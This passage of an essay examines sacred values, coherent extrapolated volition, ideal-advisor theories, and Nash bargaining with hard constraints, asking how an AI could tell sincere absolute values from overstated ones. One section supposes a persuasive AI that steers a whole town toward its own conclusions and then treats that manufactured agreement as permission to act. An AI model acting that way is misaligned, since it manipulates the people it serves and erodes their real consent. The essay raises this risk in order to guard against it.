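The experiments offer some support for this. In the earnings experiment, students rated the false report as clearly dishonest (−1.17 on a scale from −2 to 2), although most of them chose it when it paid. They evidently hadn't convinced themselves it was honest. Falk and Szech asked people who had let a mouse die how bad their conscience felt. According to a passage quoted by Lifehacker Australia, those who had bargained felt less bad than those who had decided alone, so guilt depended on the setting as well as on what people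 had done.

*Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a press report on the mouse experiment, makes a similar point about shoppers. Many people object to child labor and cruelty to animals, then look for the cheapest clothes and meat. Perhaps they care less than they say, or aren't thinking about these things when they shop.

Asking people for a price may lead them to give less weight to moral concerns. In five studies reported in *Response mode effects and moral values* (Irwin and Baron, 2001), people judged products with moral drawbacks or advantages. Their moral attitudes had more influence on how likely they said they were to buy a product than on the prices they gave. The influence on prices was especially weak when they priced a product as a whole. For example, a shopper might say she would probably not buy a table made of rainforest wood, but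 take little off its price when asked what it is worth.

Prices can also be a poor guide to ordinary choices. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, found that ratings of how much people liked things predicted their choices better than the prices they stated with real money at stake. An incentive-compatible auction gives people a reason to report their price honestly, but it doesn't ensure that they considered everything they care about when setting it.

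Other people object to pricing questions. Lichtenstein and colleagues mention surveys about environmental damage in which respondents filled the margins with angry lectures to the researchers instead of naming a sum. Iliev and colleagues explain that people can see an offer of compensation as a bribe. Real money may therefore lead some people to forget their values and others to defend them.

Regret doesn't always show that a value is non-negotiable. If a woman feels terrible about accepting €10 for a mouse's life but would accept the same offer every week, she is treating that life as something she can trade. Researchers could test her regret by letting her pay to cancel the sale or to prevent further offers. If she pays, she has given up money to uphold the value she violated.

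## Whether values that give way on reflection were ever absolute

Suppose the residents of a town say that nobody may ever build on its old burial ground, however great the benefit. An interviewer asks them to imagine a flood barrier there that would save hundreds of lives, and after an hour of questions most of them would allow it. Perhaps they had never thought about floods and the conversation corrected a careless answer, or perhaps they meant what they said and the questions wore them down. An AI meant to serve people's idealized values would have to decide which happened before it knew whether to build the barrier.

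### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) made an early proposal for such an AI. It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. It would also have to extrapolate people in ways they would approve of, so it would check whether a person wants a desire to count before counting it.

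For example, Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve is dangerous. In fact he hates Steve, though he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If the hatred faded, Fred would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

The same reasoning could support either side at the burial ground, so CEV does not automatically favor the person who gives way. One resident may see her willingness to give up the graves as a weakness and want the AI to ignore it, while her neighbor may see his refusal to give them up as a superstition he would like to outgrow.

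Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. A resident's extrapolated self might approve of the barrier in some versions and oppose it in others.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain if she got a banana and also if she didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance she would readily agree, at a medium distance she would need long education and argument, and at a long distance she would find it incomprehensible.

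All three should weaken a "yes" more than a "no." Suppose humanity's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By this standard, an AI should need more confidence to dig up the graves than to leave them alone. The rule is less helpful if leaving the graves alone means that people drown, because those people's extrapolated selves would say no to that too. Before publishing, Yudkowsky also worried that the rules on agreement and influence could make a flawed first design too hard to replace.

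### Ideal advisors and their critics

CEV resembles an older family of philosophical theories called ideal-advisor theories, which hold that what is good for a person is whatever a fully informed and perfectly rational version of her would advise her to pursue. Henry Sidgwick considered a related idea in 1874, and Peter Railton defended a version in 1986. The theories appeal to the ideal self's advice because what she wants for herself may differ from what she would advise. For example, someone going to the movies should look up the showtimes, but her fully informed self has no wish to look them up because she already knows them.

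In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author point out that an ideal-advisor theory has to be right in every case because it defines what is good for someone. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), by contrast, is a way for an AI to find out what is good for that person, so it could be useful even if it were only roughly accurate.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the ideal-advisor approach is unworkable. One problem is that a person's outlook changes over time, so she has many ideal selves, who may give conflicting advice. She may also be unable to judge some lives without living them, and living one may leave her unable to judge the next fairly. She could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but remembering a life with a different outlook may be nothing like living it. The process might also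 drive her mad. Finally, after experiencing the perfection of her ideal self, she might decide that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati raised two further objections, which Norlin (1995) reviews. The first is that the advisor may care about things the actual person doesn't. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. The second is that an advisor who could fully appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of callousness might have no personality of her own that would lead her to prefer one. Norlin replies that Rosati never shows such an advisor to be impossible. Both objections also apply only to theories that require complete information, and a theory based on what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing might avoid them. *Against utilitarianism*, a summary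 of the debate by the blogger gwern, similarly concludes that much of Sobel's argument depends on requiring the advisor never to make a mistake.

These objections apply to protected values. To advise the town, a resident's ideal self might have to understand both a life spent tending the family graves and a life in which the graves are just land. After living the second, she might no longer feel what her refusal was meant to protect. A reply in the comments on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, apparently by Yudkowsky, gives a more extreme case. If Yudkowsky became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but that is no reason to give him heroin now. The reply proposes using a person's present values to judge possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires. By that standard, the resident would have to agree to the barrier after an hour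 of questions and also approve, by her present values, of how the questions changed her. But her present values may include the careless answer that the questions were meant to correct.

To deal with conflicting advisors, crazy88 and the co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, each extrapolated along a different path, and letting some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. They warn that choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad" if most paths lead to insanity. Similarly, if most paths involve pressing the person to name a price for a protected value, the versions who gave in could outvote those who were never asked.

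A more basic question is why anyone should defer to an improved version of herself. The philosopher David Enoch compares idealizing a person to putting a new battery in a watch. A new battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's own desires determine what is good for her, there seems to be nothing for the improved desires to get right. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, answers that information shows her what her options would really be like. Similarly, people in a taste test cleanse their palates between flavors of ice cream so that they taste the ice cream and not their toothpaste. *On the limits of idealized values* adds that people already reflect in this way when they ask what they would think if they understood a situation better.

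Sobel's answer helps in the burial ground case because it applies to only some ways of changing someone's mind. Telling a resident how high the river could rise gives her a more accurate idea of what refusing would mean, while repeating the question until she is tired or making her feel foolish does not.

### The case for correction

The argument that people who give way are correcting a mistake has four steps:

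1. A person's values are the standards she endorses after thinking, so her first answer may misreport them.
2. Some people give absolute answers because they haven't thought of any exceptions.
3. If someone thinks of an exception and accepts it, she has found out that her standards were never absolute.
4. Her revised answer is therefore a better guide to her values than her first one.

Baron and Leshner argue that people construct their values by thinking, much as they construct concepts, and that very young children may have desires but no values. If so, people can also construct their values badly. A resident who says "never" may have been picturing a supermarket on the graves, and then applied a sensible rule about supermarkets to every other case.

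There is good evidence for the second step, particularly from opponents of genetically modified food, most of whom would welcome it in an imagined world where it was safe and useful. But the explanation doesn't cover everyone. Baron, in *Value Analysis of Political Behavior* (2003), asked people whether the government should allow practices such as cloning a brilliant scientist or giving ordinary children a harmless drug to improve their schoolwork. In 28 percent of cases, they said the government should never allow the practice, however great the need. When asked to suppose that allowing it would have better consequences than banning it, they still chose a ban in 20 percent of cases, and said they could not imagine this in another 9 percent. Together these come to about the original 28 percent, which suggests that few absolutists changed their minds, although the averages don't show whether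 the same people gave both answers.

The third step is the most doubtful, because a question can change a person's standards as well as reveal them. Baron and Andrea Gurmankin studied "debiasing," or reducing what they consider errors of judgment. In one problem, treatment A cures 50 of 100 patients, while treatment B cures 80 but gives 20 of the 100 a different, equally serious illness. Some participants also read a summary that said 50 people would be ill after treatment A and 40 after treatment B. Across several such problems, summaries like this slightly reduced the bias, and most participants thought they were fair. Baron concludes that answers that change with the description are not people's "last, most-considered view."

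That conclusion applies to the new answers too, since they also depend on a description. "Bias" here means a departure from utilitarianism, which Baron openly assumes as the standard. Someone who thinks it is worse for a doctor to make a patient ill than to leave one uncured would say the summary leaves out what matters most to her. Similarly, "200 graves moved, 400 lives saved" accurately summarizes the barrier's effects but omits whose graves they are.

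Another of Baron's examples is more convincing. Many people would rather give every patient in a health plan a test that prevents 1,000 cancers than give half of them, chosen at random, a test that prevents 1,100. But some switched when they learned that the plan also covered patients in another state, where the test wasn't available. They had wanted to treat everyone equally, and realized that they couldn't do so anyway. This fact undermined their reason for their original choice, so they could switch without becoming utilitarians.

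Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, adds that absolutes can help people avoid thinking. People who don't eat meat never have to weigh the price of a steak against its taste, and a sacred value makes it feel right to skip the comparison. Sloman also describes a study by the political scientist Morgan Marietta, in which students read either absolutist arguments or arguments about consequences on issues such as the death penalty. The absolutist arguments didn't change their opinions, but made them more likely to say that the issue was too important for ordinary democratic politics. Persuasion can therefore produce absolute answers too, so the answer people give before a challenge may already reflect outside influence.

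However, most of Sloman's case is about the harm sacred values do, such as preventing compromise and encouraging people to force their views on others. Sloman admits to holding one, a belief that carmakers should soon have to produce only electric cars, and would not want voters to interfere with it. A value can cause these harms even if its holder would keep it after careful thought. Sloman also grants that good citizens need some sacred values, such as a rule against harming others.

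### The case that naming a price abandons the value

The opposing argument is that someone who names a price for a friendship has stopped being a friend, rather than discovered what the friendship was worth to her. Chang (2001) examines this idea in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, using an example in which an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her friendship with a woman named Eve.

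The philosopher Joseph Raz held that refusing such offers, and resenting the suggestion that one might accept, is part of being a friend. As Chang reconstructs the argument, the refusal must express some belief about how friendship compares with money. A friend can't believe that the friendship is worth less than the money, or exactly as much. Nor, according to Raz, can she believe it is worth more, because then she should be happy to buy friendships. That leaves only the belief that the two cannot be compared. Raz concludes that people who think money matters more than friends are "simply incapable of having friends," rather than mistaken.

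Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because part of what makes the relationship a friendship is that it cannot be compared with money. On Raz's view, friendship is neither better nor worse than money, nor equal to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses the word "incommensurable" in the same sense. Giving friendship lexical priority is different, because it still ranks friendship above money.

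Raz allows for indirect exchanges of friendship for money. Many people move away for a better-paid job and lose friends as a result, and nobody thinks they sold their friends. Jobs and friendships are both parts of a life, and people may balance them in their own way, but taking cash to drop a friend has a different meaning.

On this view, the family with the burial ground could give way in two different ways. If a developer persuades them to accept $5 million for their ancestors' graves, they may no longer have the relationship to the dead that made them refuse. If they let the town move the graves because the river is going to flood, they are balancing one important part of life against another, like someone who moves away for work. An advocate of correction could agree with both judgments, but the two sides still disagree, mainly about the cash sale.

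Chang accepts for the sake of argument that friends must refuse and resent the offer, but denies that they must believe friendship and money can't be compared. Surely a good friend can think her friendship is worth more than a dollar. And if someone has never considered whether the two are comparable until a philosopher asks her, her answer can hardly determine whether her past friendships were real. Being *willing* to sell a friend for a dollar, however, would show that she doesn't know what friendship is.

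If this is right, researchers can safely ask the family whether the graves matter more than $5 million. They have more reason to worry about a method that gets the family to agree to a sale.

Elizabeth Anderson makes a related argument about public decisions. In a passage quoted by Baron and Leshner, she objects that cost-benefit analysis ignores the possibility that endangered species are "unique and irreplaceable higher goods." The difference between higher and lower goods supports rules against trading one for the other, and putting both on a single scale removes that difference. On this view, a survey that asks what the graves are worth in dollars is flawed whatever people answer. Chang replies that Anderson misunderstands what makes goods comparable, and suggests that philosophers have mistaken an emphatic kind of comparability for incomparability. Whichever of them is right, a resident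 could say that the graves matter far more than a parking lot and still think it wrong to sell them.

Tetlock and colleagues apply Raz's idea to psychology with their slogan "to compare is to destroy." They suggest that even considering a taboo trade can taint people, because people tend to accept an idea briefly before rejecting it. If so, asking for counterexamples might damage the value researchers are trying to measure.

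The experiments don't show that considering a trade damages a person's commitment to a value. People who had considered taboo trades became more willing to campaign for the threatened value, which suggests that their commitment was intact. Some of Baron and Leshner's participants kept their absolute answer even after thinking of an acceptable exception. "To compare is to destroy" seems to describe how communities judge people who make these comparisons better than it describes the effect on those people.

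Even when someone abandons a value, she may be better off without it. A town that has always refused to bury outsiders in its cemetery might give in after getting to know a family of newcomers. The residents would have lost a sacred value, and most people would call this an improvement. So an AI needs to know both whether a value survived questioning and, if it didn't, whether the person has reason to trust the way she changed.

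### Signs of correction and signs of pressure

Four signs could help to tell the two apart.

| Sign | Result that would suggest correction | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | She changes her answer because she has learned something about the options | Tested on a few issues, mostly with imagined facts |
| Agreement across descriptions | She gives the same answer however an honest interviewer describes the choice | Tested, but often by comparing different people |
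| Later endorsement | She still approves of her new answer months later | Tested for refusals to sell; a proposal for people who gave way |
| Equal challenge | She reaches the same answer whichever way the questions push her | A proposal |

**New facts** are the easiest sign to defend, because they fit Sobel's reason for idealizing people. But researchers have usually asked participants to suppose something, such as that modified food is safe or that the poor would not be driven to sell their organs. Someone who gives way under a supposition has agreed only to a conditional. An AI should record that a resident would accept the barrier *if* it would save lives and nothing else would, and then check whether both conditions hold.

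**Agreement across descriptions** is better at showing that a person's answer is unsettled than at showing which answer to accept. In Bartels and Medin's dam problem, people with protected values looked unusually strict in one format and unusually willing to trade in another. Baron also found that protected values had less influence when people imagined themselves as the official solely responsible for a decision than as a citizen answering a survey. People imagining the official's role may think harder about the consequences, or may feel obliged to set their personal convictions aside. The difference doesn't show which role's answer is closer to what the person would want on reflection.

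**Later endorsement** guards against answers given to please an interviewer or end the conversation. The follow-up by Berns and colleagues showed that refusals to sell can last. But Baron and Leshner measured the effect of counterexamples by repeating the questions in the same study, so their results don't show whether people who dropped an absolute were still glad of it later. Approval can also result from the damage itself, as with the heroin addict. It would be more convincing if the person would also have approved before the interview, given a full account of how it would change her mind.

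**Equal challenge** would address a bias in the usual procedure. Researchers press people who say "never" to find an exception, but they rarely press people who say that everything has its price. Someone in the second group may not have thought about selling a friend. At the end of their first experiment, Baron and Leshner asked students for more examples of protected values, and the students suggested eating a dying companion, dropping an atom bomb and executing minors. But Baron and Leshner were looking for material for the next questionnaire, not testing whether people who were willing to trade would reconsider. If such questions turned as many traders into absolutists as the usual ones turn absolutists into traders, the direction of the questioning would explain the results better than reflection does.

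None of these signs is enough by itself. The case that reflection corrected a resident's view would be strongest if she changed her mind because of a true fact about the river, kept her new answer when the interviewer described the plan as digging up her grandparents, resisted equally good arguments for the opposite view, and was still glad of the change a year later.

### When an AI asks the questions

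In Yudkowsky's description of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would predict people's wishes from a detailed model of their minds, so it would not have to interview them. An AI without such a model would have to ask people what they want, and its questions might create the answers. Question order had a large effect in one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, and any interview has to use some order, so there may be no neutral way to conduct one.

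The habits of 50 human interviewers might partly cancel out, but a single AI that asked every resident to think about exceptions first could nudge the whole town in the same direction. This is a particular problem for CEV, under which an AI acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree, because the AI might take agreement it had produced as permission to act.

Persuasive skill would make this problem worse. Yudkowsky advises human helpers never to go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting each other's wishes and too fond of meddling "for their own good." If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky thinks AIs need different precautions. One reason they might is that ready agreement is reassuring only if it is hard to get. A sufficiently persuasive AI could get the residents to accept or refuse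 the barrier, and make them feel either way that they had known the answer all along.

As a precaution, two versions of the AI could interview similar groups of residents using the same facts. One would look for exceptions to the rule against building on the graves, and the other would look for reasons to keep it. A third group would answer the questions without being challenged. If the groups' answers differed widely, that would mean the answers depended heavily on the interviewer. In CEV's terms this would be a kind of spread, and when there is too much spread, Yudkowsky wants a young AI to stop guessing and either call a programmer or shut down safely. For the town, that would mean leaving the graves where they are for now, which is safe only if the river stays low.

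## Deciding which values a bargain must treat as hard constraints

Even if the interviews establish what each resident wants on reflection, the residents may still disagree about the burial ground. An AI that serves the whole town could try to work out what bargain they would strike. Economists have a standard way to do this for people who will trade anything off, but it fails when somebody says that one item is non-negotiable. The AI would first have to decide which of these claims to take literally.

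### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for what two people bargaining in good faith would agree on. Each of them has a utility u for every possible agreement, and a utility d for the disagreement point, which is what happens if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximizes

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

the product of their gains over disagreement. Multiplying the gains favors even splits. In an example from Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, an agreement that gives both people a gain of 4 scores 16, while one that gives them gains of 2 and 6 scores only 12.

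This is the only formula that meets four conditions:

- Multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number makes no difference.
- No other available agreement is better for one person and at least as good for the other.
- People in identical positions do equally well.
- Removing an agreement that they would not have chosen makes no difference.

The first condition limits what people can gain by exaggerating. If one resident claims to care ten times as much about everything, every product becomes ten times larger, so the same agreement still has the largest product. To change the result, she has to exaggerate how much she cares about one thing compared with others.

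*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the formula to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The theories are the bargainers, and each theory's gain gets an exponent equal to the probability she gives that theory. In a town, the exponents could represent the sizes of the groups. A group could not gain influence by splitting into two identical halves, because their exponents would add up to the original one. With vetoes, however, one resident can block the flood barrier as effectively as a thousand can.

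### Why lexical priority does not fit

The formula needs a number for how each person rates each agreement, and the size of the differences between those numbers must be meaningful. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that every theory satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory when outcomes are uncertain, and say they do not know how to do without this assumption. Kaczmarek and colleagues also consider only theories that can provide such numbers.

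Someone with lexical priorities violates one of those axioms, continuity, so no single number can represent her view of an agreement. Giving the loss of the graves a utility of minus infinity doesn't solve this. If the graves are lost at the disagreement point, her gain from every agreement that saves them is infinite, so the formula can't rank those agreements.

A simple repair is to treat her value as a hard constraint. The AI first discards every agreement that violates it, then applies the formula to the rest using her ordinary utilities. This works if some acceptable agreements remain and the violation would not happen anyway without a deal, but it gives people a reason to claim constraints they don't have.

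### A worked bargain

Suppose A and B have 100 units of a resource to divide. A practice, X, would give B a benefit worth 30 units and A a loss equivalent to 10. If they fail to agree, both get nothing.

If they can divide the units however they like, allowing X raises the total value from 100 to 120. The formula splits this evenly, so each ends up with 60, compared with 50 without X. A receives 70 units but loses 10 from X, while B receives 30 units and gains 30 from X.

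The table shows what happens if A misstates the cost. In the last two rows, each person's share is fixed at 50 units and neither can pay the other.

| Can they make side payments? | What A says about X | Result | A truly gets | B truly gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It costs me 10 (true) | X allowed | 60 | 60 |
| Yes | It costs me 25 | X allowed | 67.5 | 52.5 |
| Yes | Never, at any price | X banned | 50 | 50 |
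| No | It costs me 10 (true) | X allowed | 40 | 80 |
| No | Never, at any price | X banned | 50 | 50 |

With side payments, A does best by exaggerating without claiming an absolute. For any reported cost c below 30, A truly gets 55 + c/2, which approaches 70 as c approaches 30. Above 30, X appears to do more harm than good, so they ban it and A drops to 50. A therefore needs a good idea of how much B wants X. B can lie too. If A reports a cost of 25 and B reports a benefit of only 15, they ban X and each ends up 10 units worse off than if both had been honest.

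A also ends up 10 units worse off by falsely calling a value absolute than by being honest. So when side payments are possible, someone who says "never" and sticks to it is either sincere or hoping for a better offer. But this holds only if the person is willing to take a payment. Many Israeli and Palestinian absolutists found material offers insulting, so A might be unable to accept the 20 extra units for tolerating X.

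When shares are fixed, A can block X by falsely claiming that its value is absolute, without giving up anything in return. A gains 10 units by lying, and B loses 30. A moderate exaggeration might be enough. If A reports that X would take 20 units from it, allowing X scores 30 × 80 = 2,400 and banning it scores 50 × 50 = 2,500, so they ban X unless they can agree on a lottery.

Sincerely treating a value as absolute can also weaken a party's position. Suppose B will practice X anyway if they fail to agree, so disagreement leaves A with −10 and B with 30. If A's loss from X really is 10, the formula gives A 40 and B 80. If A would give up anything to stop X, B could demand nearly all 100 units in return for stopping. As Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, a party that stands to gain little from an agreement is in a stronger bargaining position.

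The choice of disagreement point helps determine whether an absolutist gets a veto or loses nearly everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available outcome for each party, doing nothing, and letting a randomly chosen party decide, but find none uniquely compelling.

### How existing proposals treat absolute claims

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI acts where people's idealized wishes agree. When wishes conflict, Yudkowsky wants strong feelings and settled convictions to count for more, so a weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Ruling out a narrow range of futures also takes less agreement than steering humanity into one. By this standard, protecting one burial ground would take much less support than banning construction wherever anyone has ever been buried.

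CEV therefore gives absolutists an advantage but not an automatic veto. Yudkowsky offers no formula for weighing these factors, so CEV gives no definite answer in the case of A and B. Because the AI would work from a model of people's minds, lying about the strength of a conviction would not help, but someone who wanted more influence could still try to make their conviction stronger.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A person who is unsure about morality imagines a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, which gives even large groups of delegates a reason to compromise with small ones. The parliament actually chooses the option with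 the most votes, so an option with hardly any support can't win by luck.

Newberry and Ord's main example includes an absolute rule. Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She gives a 40 percent probability to a theory that counts only human welfare, which favors the pie. She gives 30 percent to a theory that counts pigs but not clams, 10 percent to one that counts all animals, and 20 percent to a rule against ever eating pork. They think the delegates would probably settle on the curry, which is few delegates' first choice but which none strongly opposes.

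The pork rule gets only 20 of the 100 delegates, however absolute it is. A theory can't gain influence overall by treating more decisions as high-stakes, because it has to spread the same votes across all of them. But the pork rule's delegates still face the same pressure as A. Without a deal, they expect the pie to have a 40 percent chance of winning. Delegates who put avoiding pork above everything else would give up all their influence on other matters to lower that chance by one percentage point.

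Newberry and Ord acknowledge that most voting systems give people a reason to misrepresent their preferences. They can avoid this problem by stipulation because their delegates are imaginary, but an AI dealing with real residents can't.

The number of decisions in a single bargain matters too. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who gives equal credence to common-sense morality and total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favors helping the homeless.

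If the two theories bargain over each decision separately, the formula has Jenny flip a coin for each, including the decision whether to kill somebody. If they bargain over both together, she kills nobody and funds the work on extinction. Each theory gets its way on the decision that matters most by its own standards, so the rule against killing prevails without being a hard constraint. The answer therefore depends on how Jenny groups her decisions, and there is no obviously correct grouping. Newberry and Ord consider a parliament that settles every decision of a lifetime at once, but it would be far too complicated to give practical guidance.

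Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the parliament with a market. They treat each theory as a trader that owns a share of the person's resources and can spend it or make deals with the others. Suppose one theory favors funding fertility treatment and the other favors funding contraception. If each spends its half on its own cause, the effects cancel out. Both theories rank buying mosquito nets to prevent malaria above that outcome, so they agree to spend everything on nets. A theory can't forbid another from spending its own share, so it has to offer something in return for a change.

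In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes similar deals between real people. Victoria, a vegetarian, agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight global poverty if her friend Paul stops eating meat. Both think the world is better for it. Since either can refuse, neither has to violate a rule about their own conduct. Ord argues that people with such rules can still find plenty to trade, and that someone who would never break a promise makes an especially reliable partner. But the right to refuse protects only a person's own conduct, so it gives Victoria no power over what other people eat.

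Moral trade also depends on what Ord calls counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal, and even Paul can't be sure of that. A false claim that a value is non-negotiable is hard to expose for the same reason, since nobody can observe what the person making it would have accepted if the other side had held out longer.

*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, considers bargains over the long-term future. People with conflicting ideals could live by them in different places, so that those with common-sense values might get the Milky Way, for example, while total utilitarians get the other galaxies. The two sides could also create goods that satisfy both, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. These arrangements could give each side nearly everything it wants without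 either needing a veto over the other.

Forethought also warns of two dangers that bear on hard constraints. The first is that majorities could ban things that matter enormously to a minority. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might see as a ban on the best things money can buy. The second is extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her resources. If everyone's absolute values were on public record, people like Alice would know exactly what to threaten.

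### Limits that AI developers choose

As of 2026, the constitutions and specifications that AI developers publish for their models include firm limits, such as never helping anyone build biological weapons. The developers chose these limits themselves, and a company can have good reasons for a firm limit that are unrelated to anyone's protected values. For instance, a fixed rule is easier to check and harder for a user to argue around.

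Limits on what a model does are also easier to combine than people's absolute values, because a model can obey any number of prohibitions by refusing to act. But if one resident says nobody may ever disturb the graves and another says the town may never let anyone drown, refusing to act could satisfy only the first. The developers' documents therefore offer little guidance on which residents' claims should bind everyone else.

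### A procedure for sorting claims

An AI could sort these claims using a series of tests inferred from the experiments' results, though nobody has tried the whole series. Each test addresses a common reason people say "never" without meaning it literally.

1. **Clarify the claim and correct the facts.** The AI asks whether "never" covers accidents, tiny risks and other people's actions, or only the resident's own consent. It also tells her what is known about the river. If she withdraws the claim once she understands the question, she had overstated it. This comes first because her later answers are hard to interpret if she has misunderstood the question. It also removed almost all the apparent absolutists about genetically modified food.
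2. **Look for exceptions, and for reasons to refuse them.** The AI helps her to think of cases in which she might allow construction, and puts equal effort into finding arguments against it. Weeks later, it asks again. An exception that she still accepts shows that her claim has limits.
3. **Change what she would get in return.** The AI compares money for her, money for the town, lives saved, better protection for other graves, and an apology from the developer. If she refuses some of these however large they are but accepts others, her claim is hard only against some exchanges.
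4. **Vary the risk and the amount of harm.** If she accepts more risk or more damage as the benefits grow, her value is probably heavy but finite.
5. **Make the claim cost something.** The AI asks what she would give up on other issues to keep the graves untouched. Someone who is bluffing should be less willing to pay. This test comes last because it may offend people, and because the earlier ones will already have dealt with many claims.

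A claim that passes all five tests is a candidate for a hard constraint. The table shows how each type of claim would enter the bargain.

| Type of claim | Example | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | She would refuse even if lives were at stake | Discards every agreement that disturbs the graves |
| Hard only against some exchanges | She would never sell the graves, but would move them to save lives | Discards only agreements that amount to a sale |
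| Heavy but finite | She would accept a shopping center if it made the town rich enough | Keeps every agreement and gives the graves a large weight |
| Overstated | She opposed a supermarket and hadn't thought about floods | Uses her corrected answer |

People may often belong in the second group. Atran and Axelrod describe follow-up interviews with Palestinians about payments to the families of suicide bombers. People would accept a small payment for the loss of a home or of a relative who had helped support the family, but larger payments disgusted them because the money would make it look as if the bomber had acted for it. An AI that recorded only their refusal of large sums would have missed the payment they considered acceptable.

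The fourth test needs the most care. Baron and Leshner suggest asking people how they would trade off small amounts, then extrapolating to larger ones. If a resident would accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance of losing the graves in return for a new clinic, her answer implies the graves are worth 10,000 clinics to her. But this assumes 10,000 clinics are worth 10,000 times as much to her as one. She may also have treated the risk as zero. Baron and Leshner don't know whether people would accept such extrapolations.

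A small risk can become a likely harm when a decision is repeated. An AI that took a one-in-ten-million risk ten million times would have about a 63 percent chance of causing the harm at least once. So it should ask whether residents would accept a policy of taking that risk repeatedly, rather than whether they would accept it once.

The best evidence on the fifth test comes from people who turn down offers that would transform their lives. The Lakota Sioux, many of whom are very poor, have refused hundreds of millions of dollars for the Black Hills, which the U.S. government has claimed since 1877. They say their claim to the land is a claim to their identity as a people. Atran and Axelrod report that many policymakers call such values "pseudo-sacred" because they think there is always room for a trade-off when resources are scarce. Atran and Axelrod reply that any refusal can be explained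 afterward as holding out for something better, but that this explanation doesn't predict what people will do. Still, even refusing this much money can't prove that no other offer would succeed.

### How sure the AI should be

Because the tests can't show for certain whether a value is absolute, the AI will make two kinds of mistake. It may treat an ordinary value as a hard constraint, or it may override a value that is absolute. Let F be the loss from the first mistake, M the loss from the second, and p the probability that the value is absolute.

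Treating the claim as hard has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, because it is a mistake only if the claim is not absolute. Treating it as negotiable has an expected loss of p × M. The AI should therefore treat the claim as hard when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

p > F ÷ (F + M).

In the bargain between A and B, a needless ban on X reduces the total from 120 to 100, so F is 20. If overriding a real absolute would be as bad as losing 180 units, the cutoff is 20 ÷ (20 + 180), or 0.1. At a 15 percent chance that A's claim is absolute, the expected loss is 17 units if the AI treats the claim as hard and 27 if it treats it as negotiable, so it should ban X. At 5 percent, the losses are 19 and 9, so it should allow X.

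The cutoff rises with the harm a needless ban would do. If X were a cancer drug and banning it needlessly would do 1,620 units of harm, the AI would have to be at least 90 percent sure before banning it. Postponing a decision can lower the cutoff. If delaying X for a year would do only 2 units of harm and the loss to A would be irreversible, a probability of just over 1 percent would justify waiting while the AI runs more tests.

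It would be hard to estimate p well. The share of people who keep an absolute answer when challenged is a poor guide, since some of Baron and Leshner's participants kept theirs right after naming an exception. Estimates from past surveys would also become less reliable once people knew about the rule, because if a 10 percent chance of being sincere is enough to win a veto, residents have good reason to try to sound sincere.

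F and M also have to be on the same scale, even though F may fall mostly on B and M mostly on A. The Nash formula avoids comparing different people's losses, but the error rule reintroduces these comparisons when someone asks for an exemption from ordinary bargaining.

Finally, under the rule the AI estimates whether a claim is absolute, but not whether it should bind anyone else. Someone could sincerely believe that no benefit would justify letting people of different races marry. If the AI is certain she means it, p is 1, and under the rule it must impose her ban however much it harms other people. So the AI also needs a limit on how much other people can lose because of one person's sincere conviction.

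### When a missed absolute counts as an infinite loss

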